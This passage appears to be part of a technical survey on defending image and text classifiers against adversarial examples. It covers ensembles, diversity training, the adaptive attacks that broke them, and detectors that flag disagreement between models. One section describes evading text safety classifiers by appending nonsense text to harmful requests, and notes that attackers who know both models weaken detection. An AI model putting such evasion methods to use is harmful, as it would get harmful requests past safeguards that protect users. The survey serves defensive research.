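The pair did much better against attackers without access to the weights. Mahmood and colleagues tested RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and refines each image with up to 10,000 queries. The pair's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. The transformer alone kept 14.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on ImageNet, so if it was the single model in this comparison, the pair reached about 81% and 58%.

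They also attacked the CIFAR-10 pair through a substitute model, a smaller transformer trained on the pair's labels for all the training images. The pair kept a robust accuracy of 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's. In preliminary tests against the large transformer alone, pretraining the substitute made the attack much stronger. With a tenth of the training data, attacks through a substitute transformer without pretraining left the target 92.4% accurate, and attacks through a convolutional VGG-16 left it 84.4% accurate. Attacks through a substitute pretrained on the same large image collection as the target reduced its accuracy to 53.0%.

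These gains probably overstate what the two architectures contribute. RayS finds the boundary by comparing the labels of slightly different images, and random selection makes those labels inconsistent. An attacker who expects this can submit each image ten times, which reveals both models' labels with a probability of 99.8%, though the attacker can then test only a tenth as many images. Resubmission also helps once the attacker has an example that fools only one of the two models, because it succeeds at least once in five submissions 97% of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found a similar weakness in another randomised defence, which mislabelled unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the defence mislabelled it.

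The substitute attack has a similar gap because it used only one substitute at a time. An attacker could train one from each family and craft inputs against both at once. Liu and colleagues' work on several source models suggests that these inputs would transfer better.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

Instead of relying on architecture for diversity, a defender can train for it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, which minimises

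sum of the members' losses − α · H − β · log V².

H is the entropy of the members' average output, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. V is the volume spanned by the members' probability vectors after the correct class is removed and each vector is rescaled to length one. For two members, V² is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. For an image of a cat, V² is 0 if both members put all their remaining probability on "dog", and 1 if one puts it on "dog" and the other on "frog". The method therefore trains the members to make different mistakes, which matters most for a rejection rule.

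*DVERGE* (2020) is instead meant to keep an attack that fools one member of an ensemble from fooling the others. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), it perturbs an image, say of a cat, until an internal layer of one member responds as it would to a different image, say of a dog. It then trains the other members to label the perturbed image "cat". *TRS* applies its penalties for similar gradients and rough loss surfaces to every pair of members, which means three pairs in an ensemble of three and 45 in an ensemble of ten.

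#### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that adaptive attacks defeated several combinations of weak defences with small perturbations, and that the combinations gave little more protection than each defence alone.

ADP-trained ensembles did no better. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 for an l∞ budget of 0.01. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how the same models performed as the attack improved.

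| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, with ten small steps | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early. The early steps of this re-evaluation exploited nothing specific to the ensemble.

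Two other ensembles in the same study failed for different reasons. In one, each network learned a different split of the classes into two groups, and the system chose the class whose pattern of groups best matched the networks' outputs. Its reported robust accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031, but its output stage made gradients numerically unstable. Attacking the scores before that stage reduced accuracy to below 20%, and targeting each wrong class several times reduced it to below 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. An attack on the average of their probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, although a more refined attack would need to fool only two of the three networks.

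*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) confirmed that DVERGE and TRS reduce transfer between members in ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. It also tested random selection among the members, comparing a standard iterated attack with one built for random selection. The second attack was consistently stronger against ADP, DVERGE and TRS, by a large margin for the last two.

A standard attack can make such an ensemble look more robust than it is. For example, suppose two members' boundaries lie 0.8 from an image in perpendicular directions, and the budget is 1. A step along the average gradient moves the image 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither, so the attack always fails. A step straight towards one boundary crosses it and succeeds half the time. Diversity helps because fooling both members would take a step of length 1.13, but each member is still as easy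 to fool as before.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A defender can also keep one model's answer and use a second model only to flag possible attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes this approach as measuring disagreement among several models, since one adversarial example may not fool them all. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared a classifier with a network trained to place similar images close together, on the theory that a different training method would reduce transfer. Its detector used the probabilities the two models gave to the classifier's chosen label, which is more informative than checking whether their labels match.

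Three detectors from 2026 use related comparisons, and their developers tested all three against attackers who know about the second model.

#### Two vision tasks on one scene

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of an object detector, which draws boxes around cars and people, and a segmentation model, which outlines them. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score combines the share of boxes that match an outline with the share of outlines that match a box, and a low score flags a possible attack.

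Thirty pairs of models were tested on driving scenes against attacks with an l∞ budget of 16/255. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. When the attack targeted only one model, every pair had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

The best pairs had similar architectures, whereas one would choose dissimilar ones for random selection. Attacks transferred well between similar models, but the second model typically reported different objects, sizes and labels from the first. When the architectures differed, the second model was less affected, so its output stayed closer to what the first model still got right. The advantage of similar architectures probably depends on the task. Two fooled models can differ in many ways on a scene with many objects, but two fooled classifiers with ten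 classes often choose the same class.

Chen and colleagues then attacked both models while rewarding consistent outputs. The average consistency score was 0.52 under this adaptive attack, compared with 0.91 for clean images and at most 0.10 when the attack targeted one model. The AUC was still 0.95. However, the models' accuracies in this test match those of a detector with a transformer backbone and a segmentation model with a convolutional one, which suggests that the test used this pair. If so, it did not cover the pairs of similar models that the researchers recommend, which may be easier to fool together because their gradients are probably better aligned.

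#### A second model trained to check the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy a classifier and train the copy, called the verifier, to recover the correct label from adversarial examples that fool the original. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's label. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean images, and the actual rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.55%.

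They attacked the classifier and the verifier together. The table shows how often examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ of 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| l2 of 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier did better than several detectors based on confidence or internal features, which the team also attacked directly, but it still missed more than half of the l∞ attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far interpret the l2 results as a failure to generalise to another type of perturbation, but the size of the budget may matter as much. On 32×32 images, as in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of at most 1.7, so the l2 budget of 3.0 is much larger. On full-size 96×96 STL-10 images, the same l∞ budget allows up to 5.2, so 3.0 is smaller, which fits the lower bypass rate on STL-10.

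The main experiments used the same architecture for both models, so the verifier's protection came from its training.

#### Text classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied classifiers that screen text for harmful requests. The attack added nonsense text to a harmful request to make one classifier score it as safe. The detector raised an alarm if a second classifier's score differed from the first one's by more than it did on 95% of clean inputs. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, the detector caught 37 of 49 evasions, or 75.5%. Random text of the same length set off the alarm only 12.2% of the time, so the detector was responding to more than strange-looking input.

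A different second classifier caught 93.9%, although it belonged to the same family as the one under attack. Leong found no clear benefit from using a different architecture (p = 0.070), but four models are too few to rule out a benefit. The method was much less reliable when the attacker knew both models, and Leong recommends using it to detect attackers who have not adapted to it.

### Why most alarms are false

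Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of clean inputs that set it off. The share of alarms that are real is then

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a detector flags every input on which its models disagree, and 1 input in 1,000 is an attack. Suppose also that the models disagree on 75% of attacks and 6% of clean inputs, the latter being about the rate for two training runs of one network on CIFAR-10. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 75 of the 100 attacks and 5,994 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 75 of the 6,069 flagged inputs, or about 1.2%, are attacks.

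Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. With perfect detection, it would be 1.6%. Adding detectors can lower that share, because each one adds false alarms. In Leong's tests, a second comparison model raised detection from 93.9% to 98.0%, or two more of the 49 evasions. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%. With 1 attack in 1,000 inputs, the share of real alarms would then fall from 1.8% to 1.0%.

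Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. Leong also tried a rule that raises an alarm only if the first model scores an input as safe and a general-purpose language model scores it as unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, the rule caught 83.7% of the attacks and flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At the same attack rate, about 11% of its alarms would be real attacks.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports a far lower false-alarm rate for a detector that examines one model's internal features instead of comparing models. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks on an image classifier and flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images, which would make about 79% of its alarms real. But these attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who also targeted the detector could have reduced the detection rate. Its results are therefore not directly comparable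 with those of detectors tested against adaptive attacks.

#### When the alarm is still useful

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. In the example with 6% disagreement, an input that sets off the alarm is about 12 times as likely to be an attack as an average input. A system can send these inputs to a slower model, ask for another photograph or have a person look at them. Refusing them all would block 80 legitimate inputs for every attack stopped.

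An alarm is also more likely to be real where attacks are more common. If 1 input in 10 is an attack, 58% of the alarms are real. An operator can look for concentrations of attacks by counting alarms per user instead of reacting to each one, and Leong likewise recommends responding to sustained disagreement. A user who submits 200 ordinary inputs would set off about 12 alarms, with a standard deviation of 3.4 if the inputs are independent. If 50 of the 200 were attacks, about 46 alarms would be expected. Counting alarms per user works only against attackers who need many submissions.

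False alarms also help find ordinary errors. The first of two runs by Bhojanapalli and colleagues mislabelled about 57% of the clean CIFAR-10 images on which the runs disagreed. Setting those images aside would reduce that run's error rate from 6.0% on all the clean images to 2.9% on the rest.
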